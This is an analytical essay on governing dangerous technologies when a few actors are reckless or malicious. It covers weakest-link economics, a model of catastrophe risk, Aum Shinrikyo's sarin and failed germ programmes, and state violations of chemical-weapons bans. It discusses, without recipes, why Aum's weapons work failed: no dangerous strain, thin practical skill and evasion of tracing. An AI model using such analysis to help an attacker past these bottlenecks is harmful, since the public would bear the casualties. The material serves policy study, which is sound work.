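# Governing dangerous technologies when a few actors are reckless or malicious

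## Why careful conduct by most people may not be enough

Societies use laws, customs and organisations to try to prevent dangerous technologies from causing large-scale harm. These technologies include chemical plants, nuclear reactors, laboratories that handle pathogens and advanced AI systems. Most people who work with them follow safety procedures, have no wish to hurt anyone, and usually have their own reasons to avoid an accident. A small share are reckless or malicious, and how much they matter depends a great deal on the technology.

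Careful conduct by most people may not be enough when one person can cause a disaster. If a dam has a hundred gates, each with its own keeper, and any open gate will flood the valley below, one keeper can flood the valley even if the other ninety-nine have done their work perfectly for years. Litter is different because each person who drops it does only a little harm. If ninety-five visitors out of a hundred take their rubbish home, a park stays nearly clean, and a warden can sweep up after the other five.

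### Totals and weakest links

Economists have a formal version of this contrast. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) noted that economists had traditionally treated the supply of a public good (something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it) as the sum of individual contributions. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the contributions and X is what the community gets, then X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules are possible and matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, X is the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ). Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest, as when one laboratory's vaccine serves the whole world.

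In a summed-effort problem, the outcome depends on the total of everyone's conduct, so a responsible majority can largely solve it. The outcome of a weakest-link problem depends on the worst-behaved actor, so a single failure can undo everyone else's care. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, sorted the problems that states face together along the same lines, into "aggregate efforts" and "weakest links". Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, illustrated the difference with small countries. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much, whereas polio survives if any country fails to eliminate it.

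Hirshleifer's main result seems encouraging for protections such as dams. People fall short of the ideal contribution by much less under the weakest-link rule than under summation. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the total, so nobody can contribute less and rely on others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

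But the result assumes that everybody wants the good and can supply a share of it. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, examines what happens when people differ in how much they value a working system relative to the effort required. Where efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio of value to effort required determines the system's reliability, and the rest free-ride. Where only the lowest effort counts, as in a weakest-link system, the person with the lowest ratio determines it. A larger group drawn from a varied population will probably contain someone with a higher ratio than before and also someone with a lower one, so a summed-effort system becomes more reliable as the group grows and a weakest-link system becomes less reliable. The weakest-link system suffers because larger groups are more varied, and growth would do it no damage if all the members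 were identical.

A country can also be a weak link without being irresponsible. Smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967, and eradicating it required every country to be free of it at the same time. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, observed that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on help from the others. Barrett, Jacquet and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-Cutting Issues*, put the outside assistance at about $100 million over roughly ten years, against benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Despite this return, voluntary contributions were meager and the campaign nearly failed. Punishing the last few countries would have achieved nothing, because they lacked money and vaccinators.

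Defence against bioterrorism is harder. Barrett and colleagues class it as a weakest-link problem because a pathogen released in any one country would expose all the others. A government that pays for prevention receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit, and it can't count on every other government to do its part. So it will tend to spend less on stopping an attack and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccine. That choice is sensible for each country individually, but it leaves prevention weak worldwide.

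Most hazards fall somewhere between those that depend on everyone's combined conduct and those that depend on the worst single actor. Harm from pollution usually depends on the total released, but one factory storing enough of a toxic chemical can do more harm in a night than a thousand careless households could in a decade. The more harm one actor can do, the closer a hazard is to the second kind.

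### Malicious, reckless and mistaken actors

Actors who might cause harm with a dangerous technology have different reasons, so a remedy that stops one may have no effect on another. A malicious actor intends the harm. A reckless actor doesn't intend it but knowingly accepts a risk of it, usually to gain or save something. A mistaken well-meaning actor acts for the common good but misjudges the risk.

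Recklessness is the most familiar of these from ordinary regulation. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) used American pollution cases in their research for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. In one, a vice-president of a Denver electroplating firm let zinc, cadmium, copper, chromium and nickel run into the city's sewers for ten years, despite 56 warnings. In another, the district manager of a sewage works in Rodeo, California, admitted to letting wastewater bypass a chlorine treatment chamber and to tampering with the monitoring, on 473 days in all. Either man could have done this without wanting to poison anyone, if he cared more about saving money than about keeping the safeguards in place.

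Well-meaning actors who make mistakes are a less familiar problem and in some ways a more troubling one, because good character does not protect against error. AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme on AI risks, describes how an organisation could honestly conclude that an AI system is safe when it is not, and argues that one such organisation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The more people who judge such a question separately, the more likely it is that one of them will be wrong enough to go ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

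Varian's paper includes a small model of malice, in which an attacker and a defender each weigh the cost of effort against the value of success. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attempts. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps trying. So threats and locks can work on a malicious person who still has something to lose. They work much less well on the few who would accept their own ruin to bring about everyone's, whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

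### How small risks add up

The search for extraterrestrial life has produced the best-known attempts to work out how bad things could get if very many people had the means to do catastrophic harm and nearly all of them were decent. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that Earth seems to be an ordinary planet, yet nobody has found evidence of intelligent life anywhere else. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) proposes as a solution that any species able to build rockets also has computers good enough to analyze its own genetic chemistry, and that soon afterwards some individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

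Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the idea into a model with two quantities. Let E be the number of actors who are able to end civilization, and let P be the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. A single actor gets through a single year without doing it with probability 1 − P. For civilization to last y years, all E actors must refrain in every one of those years, so the survival probability is

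(1 − P)^(Ey).

This is the weakest-link rule with chance added: civilization survives only if the worst-behaved of the E actors holds back. Setting the expression equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which for small P is about 0.7/(EP). (The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded.)

Sotos estimated E at about 180,000 researchers, using publication data from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

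| Yearly probability P for each actor | Chance of catastrophe in any one year | Median survival time | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 16% | about 4 years | about 1 in 66 million |
| 1 in ten million | about 1.8% | about 39 years | about 17% |
| 1 in a hundred million | about 0.18% | about 390 years | about 84% |

Sotos's own estimate of a civilization's median lifespan, decades to centuries even on optimistic assumptions about human psychology, matches the lower two rows. He also noted that after eighty such periods only one civilization in 10²⁴ would be left, since each period halves the number remaining. That would leave few enough civilizations in the galaxy to explain why we have detected no others.

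The figure of 180,000 counts people who have written genetics papers. It is a proxy for how many people might have the relevant skills if technology someday allowed an individual to make a weapon that could end civilization. No such weapon is known to be within reach of an individual geneticist, and the true E today could well be zero. P was not measured either. The model can still show how low P must be when E is large. To reach a median of a thousand years with 180,000 capable people, each of them would have to pose a yearly risk of about one in 260 million. No psychological test comes close to distinguishing a person at that level from someone ten times as risky.

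The formula also shows why a responsible majority doesn't guarantee safety. When the probabilities are small, the yearly danger almost equals the sum of the individual values of P. An average of one in ten million across 180,000 people adds up to 1.8 per cent a year. Civilization's prospects would barely change if one person carried all of that risk and the other 179,999 carried none.

For a given average probability of attack, differences between actors lower the chance that everyone refrains. That chance is the product of each actor's (1 − P), where P is the probability that the actor strikes, and for a fixed average the product is largest when all the terms are equal. The effect is too small to notice when the probabilities are tiny, but it becomes plain when they are larger. Among a hundred actors whose yearly probabilities average one per cent, the chance that none strikes in a year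 is 37 per cent if all have the same probability, 25 per cent if two have a probability of fifty per cent each and the others zero, and zero if one is certain to strike.

Uncertainty about P has the opposite effect from differences between actors, though the two are easily confused. Suppose all actors are alike, but P is equally likely to be one in a hundred million or nineteen in a hundred million. The average is again one in ten million. Putting that average into the formula gives a 17 per cent chance of lasting a century, but the correct calculation averages the chances for the two values of P (84 per cent and 3 per cent), which gives about 43 per cent. Different actors all exist together, so the most dangerous one can still act, whereas only one estimate of P is true, and it may be the lower one. Using a single best guess in Sotos's formula therefore tends to underestimate the chance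 of survival, though the uncertainty does not make the world any safer.

The assumption that E and P stay constant matters even more. E could grow as skills and equipment spread. If P were one in a hundred million but E doubled every ten years from 180,000, the median would drop from about 390 years to about 48. Protection can also improve, for example through better vaccines or better control of materials. If P started at one in ten million and the yearly danger halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would stay finite, and civilization would have roughly a 77 per cent chance of never ending this way. The model predicts certain destruction because it holds the danger constant forever.

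In Sotos's model, the weapon also never fails. A real attacker would have to design it, make it, avoid detection and spread it across the world, and could fail at any step. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, each median in the table would be a hundred times longer.

The last assumption is that people act independently, and it's hard to tell whether this makes the estimate of survival time too long or too short. If attempts cluster, so that several people strike in the same year, then the same average P leaves more years without any attempt, and survival lasts longer. People in laboratories and firms also watch one another, which lowers P. But bad conduct can spread. AI Safety Fundamentals describes a developer who expects a rival to release a dangerous system and so cuts corners to release its own first, believing its version will be less harmful. The rival then cuts more corners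 in turn. In that case, one careless actor raises P for all the others.

### Four responses, and why they bind the careful too

In the model, the risk can be reduced only by lowering the number of capable actors, the chance that each of them causes a disaster, or the chance that one person's act escalates into a catastrophe. Governments and professions have four broad kinds of response.

Containment restricts a dangerous capability to a limited group of supervised users. It lowers E, often by controlling some scarce material or service that every user needs. Its great advantage over the other responses is that it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But it burdens everyone who would have used the capability well, and it gets harder as knowledge spreads.

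Regulation sets legal duties and backs them with inspection and penalties. It lowers P, chiefly among reckless actors, who by definition accept a risk for the sake of a gain and may stop when the gain disappears. Norms are shared expectations about conduct that people uphold through approval and disapproval. They also lower P, and they can influence conduct in places inspectors don't visit. Thornton and colleagues review studies in which firms obey environmental rules even where enforcement seems unlikely, out of a sense of duty or for fear of what neighbours, journalists and customers might do. A norm of consulting others before taking a risky step also gives a well-meaning but mistaken actor the chance to hear that he is wrong.

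Institutional design arranges decisions and incentives so that one actor's bad conduct does less damage or is less tempting. A simple example is a rule that two people must turn their keys together. Between countries, institutional design matters more than anything else because no world government can compel them. Barrett and colleagues argue that agreements between states must be self-enforcing, and that an ordinary treaty may be poorly suited to a weakest-link problem because joining is voluntary and the solution requires every state to take part. The World Health Organization's constitution partly avoids this difficulty by binding every member to the regulations its assembly adopts unless the member explicitly refuses.

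All four of these burden people who were never going to hurt anyone. Most of the 180,000 geneticists would fill in the forms, wait for the permits and see no benefit. The burden is justified partly because nobody can identify the dangerous few in advance, but mainly because careful actors follow burdensome rules more readily when they know that careless ones cannot undercut them.

In Varian's analysis of a weakest-link system, each person's best move is to match the other's effort, up to the point where more effort is no longer worthwhile. People who expect high effort from each other will supply it, but if they expect low effort, low effort is the rational choice, because raising one stretch of a wall is useless when the enemy can climb over a lower one. Both situations are stable, and good intentions alone aren't enough to bring about the better one. A legal standard of due care can bring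 it about. Varian shows that if anyone who falls below the standard must pay for the resulting failure, meeting it becomes each person's best choice as long as the others meet it, and because the standard is published, everyone knows what to expect of the rest.

In summed-effort problems, the worry is competition. Barrett and colleagues describe how countries that cut pollution raise their own industry's costs, so production and its pollution move to countries that did not cut. The responsible countries bear the cost of the clean-up and also lose business. According to Anomaly, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, addressed this problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only 38 wealthy countries and gave them no assurance that their efforts would be enough.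 Anomaly also cautions that treaty design does not explain the whole difference, because the ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not.

Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, held that 20 per cent of the population would comply with any regulation, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 per cent would go along as long as the 5 per cent were caught and punished. These figures were only his impression, but Thornton and colleagues partly tested the idea on firms. They chose eight publicised penalties for environmental offences and telephoned officials at 233 businesses in the same industries. Only 42 per cent recognised the case from their own industry, but 89 per cent could name some penalty against another firm, and 63 per cent said they had taken some action on compliance after hearing of such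 cases. Since most of the firms were already complying for other reasons, the researchers concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their own routines and reassured them that obeying the law was not foolish.

This evidence gives moderate support. The respondents were responsible for their firms' compliance and had reason to present those firms as diligent, and the researchers say they did not design the study as a rigorous test. The study also concerns offences that inspectors can find and punish afterwards, in industries where one violation is about as harmful as another. Such assurance works on Bowles's 75 per cent. It can stop a small irresponsible minority from growing into a large one, which may be all that a summed-effort problem requires. His 5 per cent remain, however, and where one of them could cause the whole catastrophe, someone has to prevent them from getting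 the means or make sure that an attempt fails.

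## Aum Shinrikyo, a group that tried to kill on a mass scale

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leaders came to welcome the end of the world and then tried to hasten it. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, millions of dollars and a small group of trained scientists. On 27 June 1994 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential district of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 they released it in five carriages of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour.

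Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, puts the toll at 8 dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. Counts differ with the method. The agency took its Matsumoto figures from criminal trial records, while its Tokyo injury figure counts people who received payments under a law for the relief of Aum's victims. The Japan Times' *Scars of the sarin attack* (2010) gave some 600 injured in Matsumoto and at least 6,252 in Tokyo, with certification still going on. The Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2001* (2001) gave an early official count of 11 dead in Tokyo, and later accounts give 14. Not all the injuries were serious. Tokyo's hospitals saw 3,227 people and admitted 493, according to the US National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). But some survivors still live with paralysed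 limbs, damaged sight or post-traumatic stress.

### From a yoga school to mass murder

The fullest account of what happened inside the movement is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and six co-authors interviewed former leaders, some of them on death row, and exchanged letters with them. According to the second edition (2012), prison interviews lasted an hour at most and could not be recorded, and the head of the biological programme did not take part. The account of that programme below therefore relies largely on his colleagues' memories.

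Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school under Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara. At first he taught that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could avert a coming apocalypse. By the end of 1989 he had 390 monks and nuns and was teaching that only Aum's members would be saved. He had also begun to think of hastening the apocalypse.

The killing began with the cover-up of an accidental death. In September 1988, while Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religious body, a member drowned during religious exercises, and the leaders secretly burned the corpse. When a friend of the dead man who knew about this decided to leave, Asahara had him strangled. He then justified the murder with a doctrine that an enlightened person may kill someone who is piling up bad karma, because death rescues the victim from hell. In November 1989 his followers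 murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

Three months later Asahara and 24 others stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 votes of about 500,000. He concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving and ordered his lieutenants to obtain botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known.

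The scientists around Asahara already had their technical skills when they joined, but none seems to have joined in order to kill. They learned to kill after joining. Masami Tsuchiya, later the chief chemist, had a master's degree and wanted a rational explanation for his religious feelings. Hideo Murai, a physicist, had grown bored with research at a steel company. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a physician, hoped to understand the altered states of consciousness that troubled him.

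### Why the biological programme failed and the chemical one partly succeeded

In 1990 Aum's members sprayed large volumes of what they took to be botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill or noticed the attacks. One member had slipped into a vat of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the group sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, again with no known human victims.

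Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, writes that Aum's anthrax program failed because the group never had a strain that could cause disease, or competent people to work with one. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, also thinks the lack of a dangerous strain is the most likely cause, and adds that the group would probably have failed at several later stages anyway.

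These failures stemmed from a lack of practical know-how. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied viruses, not bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* similarly distinguishes technical knowledge, which a manual can pass on, from knowledge that people acquire only by doing the work. Tsuchiya, by contrast, had trained in the right discipline and could buy equipment and materials on the open market.

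Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. A small group of leaders did nearly all the sensitive work themselves, including driving the trucks. That kept the programme hidden but cut the leaders off from others who might have helped. As Bleek describes, Aum also avoided the legitimate collections that supply microbes to laboratories, presumably because investigators could have traced an order.

Aum's hierarchy also hindered its weapons work. Asahara could start a weapons programme by giving an order, but Danzig and colleagues found that authority and money went to people who were poorly placed to judge the work. Lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Endo told two colleagues that he had mastered a difficult laboratory technique in two weeks. According to Leitenberg, a postdoctoral researcher in an established laboratory had tried the same technique for six months without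 success.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons, but never produced them on the scale it wanted. The second edition of the CNAS study, correcting the first, reports that Aum made a substantial amount of sarin in the laboratory but none in the factory it built for mass production. Nakagawa believed that the factory would have worked within a few more years. That is one prisoner's guess about a plan that was never completed, though according to the study, Aum's chemical capability was greater than the subway attack revealed.

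According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned on 18 March 1995 that a police raid was likely and ordered sarin made for an attack on Tokyo, which took place two days later. The sarin was hurriedly made and dilute, which is probably part of the reason that the attack killed 13 people and not many more.

The group did not give up after repeated accidents and failures. Danzig and colleagues therefore treat its early failures as a warning, because people who keep trying may eventually learn. A government that had seen only the harmless spraying of 1990 might easily have concluded that Aum was ridiculous.

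### The warnings before the subway attack

People outside Aum did much of what a responsible majority can do. Parents complained that it was taking their children and money, Sakamoto exposed its false claims on the radio, and a weekly magazine ran a seven-part series against it. In 1989 the Tokyo government at first refused to recognise Aum as a religious corporation because of the parents' protests. Members then besieged officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and the government relented in August. Recognition gave Aum tax advantages and legal protection from state interference.

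The police were slow to follow up on evidence about Aum. They found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat but did not visit the group until 16 days after the murders, by which time Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building complained of a stench and of a jelly-like substance falling on their street. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

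The evidence became much stronger after the Matsumoto attack, though the local police lost time by suspecting an innocent resident. Takashi Kakimi, who then headed the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau, describes the sequence of events in *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* (2025), according to a review on Nippon.com. The victims included a judge hearing a civil case about Aum. An Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, and an Aum newsletter had mentioned sarin before the attack. In the autumn the police took soil from outside an Aum facility where fumes had killed plants, and on 16 November 1994, four months before the subway attack, the agency's laboratory confirmed traces of sarin in it.

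According to the National Academies, no raid followed mainly because the Religious Corporation Law barred investigation of a registered group's "activities or doctrine". They also point out that Japan had no law against making chemical weapons, and that Aum met every challenge with lawsuits. Kakimi stresses practical obstacles. Senior officials feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, and the Tokyo police, who had the best investigators, could not join because Aum had committed no known crime in Tokyo.

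The legal obstacles cannot fully explain why the police did not raid Aum sooner. Matsumoto was a murder case, so they could investigate it without a specific law against making sarin, and the Religious Corporation Law was still in force when they finally raided the group. A ban on manufacture would still have helped, because the soil sample alone could then have justified a search. Kakimi was an official with a reputation to defend, but later events support what he says about jurisdiction. On 28 February 1995, Aum members kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya in Tokyo, and he died in captivity. The kidnapping gave the Tokyo police jurisdiction, and they planned a raid for 22 March on a warrant for that crime.

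Aum attacked before the police acted. Six of its followers served in the Tokyo police, so a leak is possible, although nobody has established one. Takaji Kunimatsu, then the national police chief, later said in an interview that the police had received a tip shortly before the attack that Aum might try to disrupt their plans. CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions, reproduced the interview.

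An earlier episode suggests that firmer policing might have delayed Aum's weapons programme. In the autumn of 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders assumed a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. Aum did not revive its biological work until 1992.

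### Japan's laws and policing afterwards

Prosecutors indicted 189 people. By the end of August 2005, 174 of them had received final judgments, according to the Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2005* (2005). Courts had sentenced 166 of them to fixed prison terms and suspended 87 of those sentences. The cases against the leaders took much longer, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in 2018.

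Parliament also closed legal gaps that the case had exposed. In April 1995 it made the manufacture and possession of sarin a crime, and later that year Japan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Lawmakers revised the Religious Corporation Law to give officials more oversight of religious bodies, and in 1996 they allowed prefectural police to pursue organised crime beyond their own prefectures. In 1997 a panel decided not to outlaw Aum under the Anti-Subversive Law (Dugdale-Pointon, 2004, *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation*). A 1999 law instead put groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder under surveillance, and the Public Security Intelligence Agency still inspects the premises of Aum's successors. The largest, Aleph, was gaining more than a hundred members a year at the time of the attack's 25th anniversary in 2020.

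No successor group has carried out another such attack. It's hard to credit the new laws with this, because the arrests had already removed nearly everyone who had planned the attacks or made the weapons, and the reformed movement says it has renounced violence. Surveillance may have helped prevent a return to violence. The ban on making sarin is easier to justify because it lets the police act before an attack, but nobody knows whether it deters people from trying.

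### How often malice and skill have met

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure of such a rich and determined group as a sign of how hard it is to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. Many people find the case reassuring because it suggests that people rarely have both the desire and the ability to kill thousands. But it may show only how much skill such an attack required in the early 1990s, and the skill required can fall.

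No complete record of attempts exists, and a group that failed quietly may have gone unnoticed. Leitenberg's survey of the quarter-century after Aum is still a useful check on both readings. The table combines the survey's main cases with Aum's own.

| Who | What they sought | What came of it | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | Biological and chemical weapons | No known biological casualties; sarin killed 21 | No dangerous strain, too little expertise, haste |
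| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, to 2001 | Anthrax | Nothing usable | No dangerous strain, unqualified staff |
| Sender of the American anthrax letters, 2001 | Anthrax | Five deaths | Sent only small amounts |
| Al-Abud network in Iraq, 2003–04 | Nerve agent and mustard gas | Nothing usable | Incompetent chemists |
| ISIS in Iraq and Syria, 2014–17 | Chlorine and mustard gas | Few casualties, no reported deaths | Poor quality, slow production |

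Leitenberg estimates that about 22 years passed between Aum's production of sarin and the next time a non-state group synthesized a chemical weapon, when ISIS made mustard gas in 2015. ISIS could work undisturbed because it controlled a large city, but its mustard gas was still poor. Leitenberg judged the threat in 2018 to be very low. He harshly criticizes the prominent Americans who had predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, as well as official threat assessments that were based on a high-quality weapon but didn't address who could make one.

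His evidence weakens those predictions, but it gives less support to the idea that malice is rare. Several groups wanted these weapons, and some spent years and a lot of money on them. Most lacked competence, as we would expect if the less comfortable reading is right.

Leitenberg attributes the anthrax letters to a highly trained researcher at the leading American biodefence laboratory, although the suspect died before any trial. If the attribution is right, malice and skill were combined inside an institution built to keep such material in responsible hands. Aum suggests another way they can combine, since it recruited educated people who meant no harm and changed what they were willing to do. Estimating the share of people who have both the skill and the wish to do harm by multiplying the share who have each would miss both routes.

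A long period without an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low. From 1990 to 2018, no private group caused mass casualties with a biological weapon. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been 10 per cent, the probability of 28 years without one would have been only about 5 per cent, so the true chance was probably lower. But with a yearly chance of 2 per cent, the probability of 28 clear years would have been 57 per cent, and the probability of an attack within a century would be about 87 per cent. These calculations also assume that the yearly chance stays constant, and the two readings differ on whether it does.

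On balance, the record supports Leitenberg's view of his own period, but it is no guarantee about later ones. Bleek thinks Aum's troubles came as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may bungle less. Researchers have begun to test in controlled trials whether AI systems are now lowering the barrier for novices. The kind of weapon also matters. Sarin harms people near where it is released, so even a competent Aum would have faced a limit that doesn't apply to a contagious disease.

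### What threats and disapproval could do

Aum's leaders knew the legal penalty for their crimes. A few days after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara gathered the killers, and a senior aide read out the criminal law that applied, which carried the death penalty. The threat did not keep them from committing further crimes, and it gave them a reason to stay, because anyone who left would endanger the others and lose the group's protection. Bleek likewise concludes that shared guilt made it hard for members to back out as the violence grew.

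Moral disapproval from outside had little effect on the inner circle, who dismissed it as religious persecution. Inside the group, social pressure encouraged violence. One leader testified that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime, so that they watched one another and each assumed someone else would object if it was wrong. After the Sakamoto murders, Nakagawa became nervous and depressed. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with recordings of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. When Danzig and colleagues asked Nakagawa whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it had not.

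Yet the group did fear the police. Its members hid bodies, dismantled their own laboratories when they expected a search, and attacked the subway probably to stop a raid. They welcomed a catastrophe for everyone else but expected to survive it, unlike Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would accept their own ruin as well. Fear of the police affected when and how they acted and slowed them down, but it did not change what they wanted, and it may have hastened the attack in March 1995. The threat of arrest delays such a group, and the police have to use that delay to take away its weapons.

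Disapproval had more effect on people further from the centre. Only about a dozen leaders carried out the attacks, and many of the members who helped probably did not know what they were helping with. When monks and nuns left the compounds to campaign in the 1990 election, many quit after encountering ordinary life again. Such members could not have talked Asahara out of his plans, but they could tell the authorities what they had seen. One follower tipped off the police about the Sakamotos' disappearance, but the police failed to find out what had happened.

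## Bans on chemical and biological weapons and the states that broke them

Governments have killed far more people with chemical weapons than Aum Shinrikyo did in Matsumoto and Tokyo. A government can employ thousands of chemists, build factories and deliver poison by aircraft or artillery, and no police force can raid it. Over the past century nearly every state has promised to give up these weapons, but a few have broken that promise.

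Large-scale use of chemical weapons began near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, when German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into the French lines. An 1899 declaration had banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, but Germany could argue that a cylinder was not a projectile. The other large armies soon copied the method. By 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million.

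### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The Geneva Protocol bans the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes how diplomats came to ban only their use. In 1920 military advisers to the League of Nations judged gas cruel but no crueller than other weapons when used against soldiers. They also thought that limits on peacetime production would not stop anyone from using gas in a war. René Viviani, a French delegate, replied that preventing the use of gas would require preventing its manufacture, which would be very difficult because many of the chemicals had commercial uses.

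At a conference in 1925, the United States proposed ending the international trade in war gases. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no gas, while their industrial neighbours could keep making it. Delegates also worried about Soviet Russia, which had stayed away from the conference. A country that gives up a weapon is worse off if one dangerous neighbour keeps it, no matter how many other countries give it up.

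So the delegates settled for a promise, barely a page long, not to use the weapons. The Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski persuaded them to include germs in it, arguing that a country could produce them cheaply and in complete secrecy, and that nobody could control how far they spread.

As Zanders explains, the Protocol worked like a contract. Each state was bound only toward the other parties, and if one of them broke its promise, the victim could reply with gas. Many governments stated this in formal reservations when they joined, which in practice made the Protocol an agreement not to use gas first. It set no limits on making or storing gas, did not protect colonies or insurgents, and had no inspectors or penalties.

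Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol by December 1935, when Italian aircraft began to attack Ethiopian soldiers and villagers with mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Italy defended this as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy over the invasion, but they did not cover oil, an import that Italy's army could not do without. The League lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won.

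### Why most armies did not use gas

The armies fighting in Europe between 1939 and 1945 had large stocks of gas and almost never used it in battle. German leaders had no moral objection to poisoning people, since they murdered millions in gas chambers. Japan used both gas and biological weapons in China, whose forces had little ability to retaliate in kind.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the German restraint. German chemists had discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin while looking for insecticides, and the Allies had no equivalent. But in 1943 Otto Ambros, an industrial chemist, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too. Ambros was wrong, but Hitler could not know that. Churchill and Roosevelt had also publicly threatened to answer gas with gas. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military staff to study gas attacks on German cities without considering morality. They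 advised against the attacks because Germany could strike back and because gas would probably not decide the war.

The staff's second reason suggests another explanation, that gas was not much use. Masks and protective clothing reduce its effect on trained troops, a change in the wind can blow it back onto the attackers, and an advancing army has to cross the ground it has just poisoned.

The best evidence that the norm itself mattered comes from the Pacific. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, so no treaty obliged it to hold back. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against American forces, and some American officers wanted to use gas against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where it would have worked well. Roosevelt had said that civilised opinion outlawed such weapons and had promised never to use them first, and the United States kept to this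 even after his death. The same government burned Japanese cities and dropped two nuclear bombs, so a general reluctance to kill civilians can't explain its restraint with gas. Fear of retaliation may also have played a part, because American planners had to consider what Germany might do in Europe until May 1945, and Japan could still have used gas against the Chinese.

Iraq broke the Protocol on a much larger scale in its war with Iran. It used mustard gas from 1983 and tabun from 1984, the first confirmed use of a nerve agent in battle. United Nations experts verified the attacks in 1984, but the Security Council did not blame Iraq by name until 1986 and never punished it, partly because several powerful members feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of chemical weapons. Western companies had sold Iraq much of the equipment and many of the ingredients for the weapons, and in 1985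 a group of exporting countries began to coordinate their controls on such sales. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, with chemical weapons. Estimates of the dead range from about 3,200 to 5,000, at least 150 times as many as Aum killed in its two sarin attacks.

| War | Could the other side reply in kind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Italy used mustard gas |
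| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | Japan used gas and biological weapons |
| Germany against the western Allies, 1939–45 | Yes | Neither side used gas in battle |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | Hardly | The United States held back |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Not at first | Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents |
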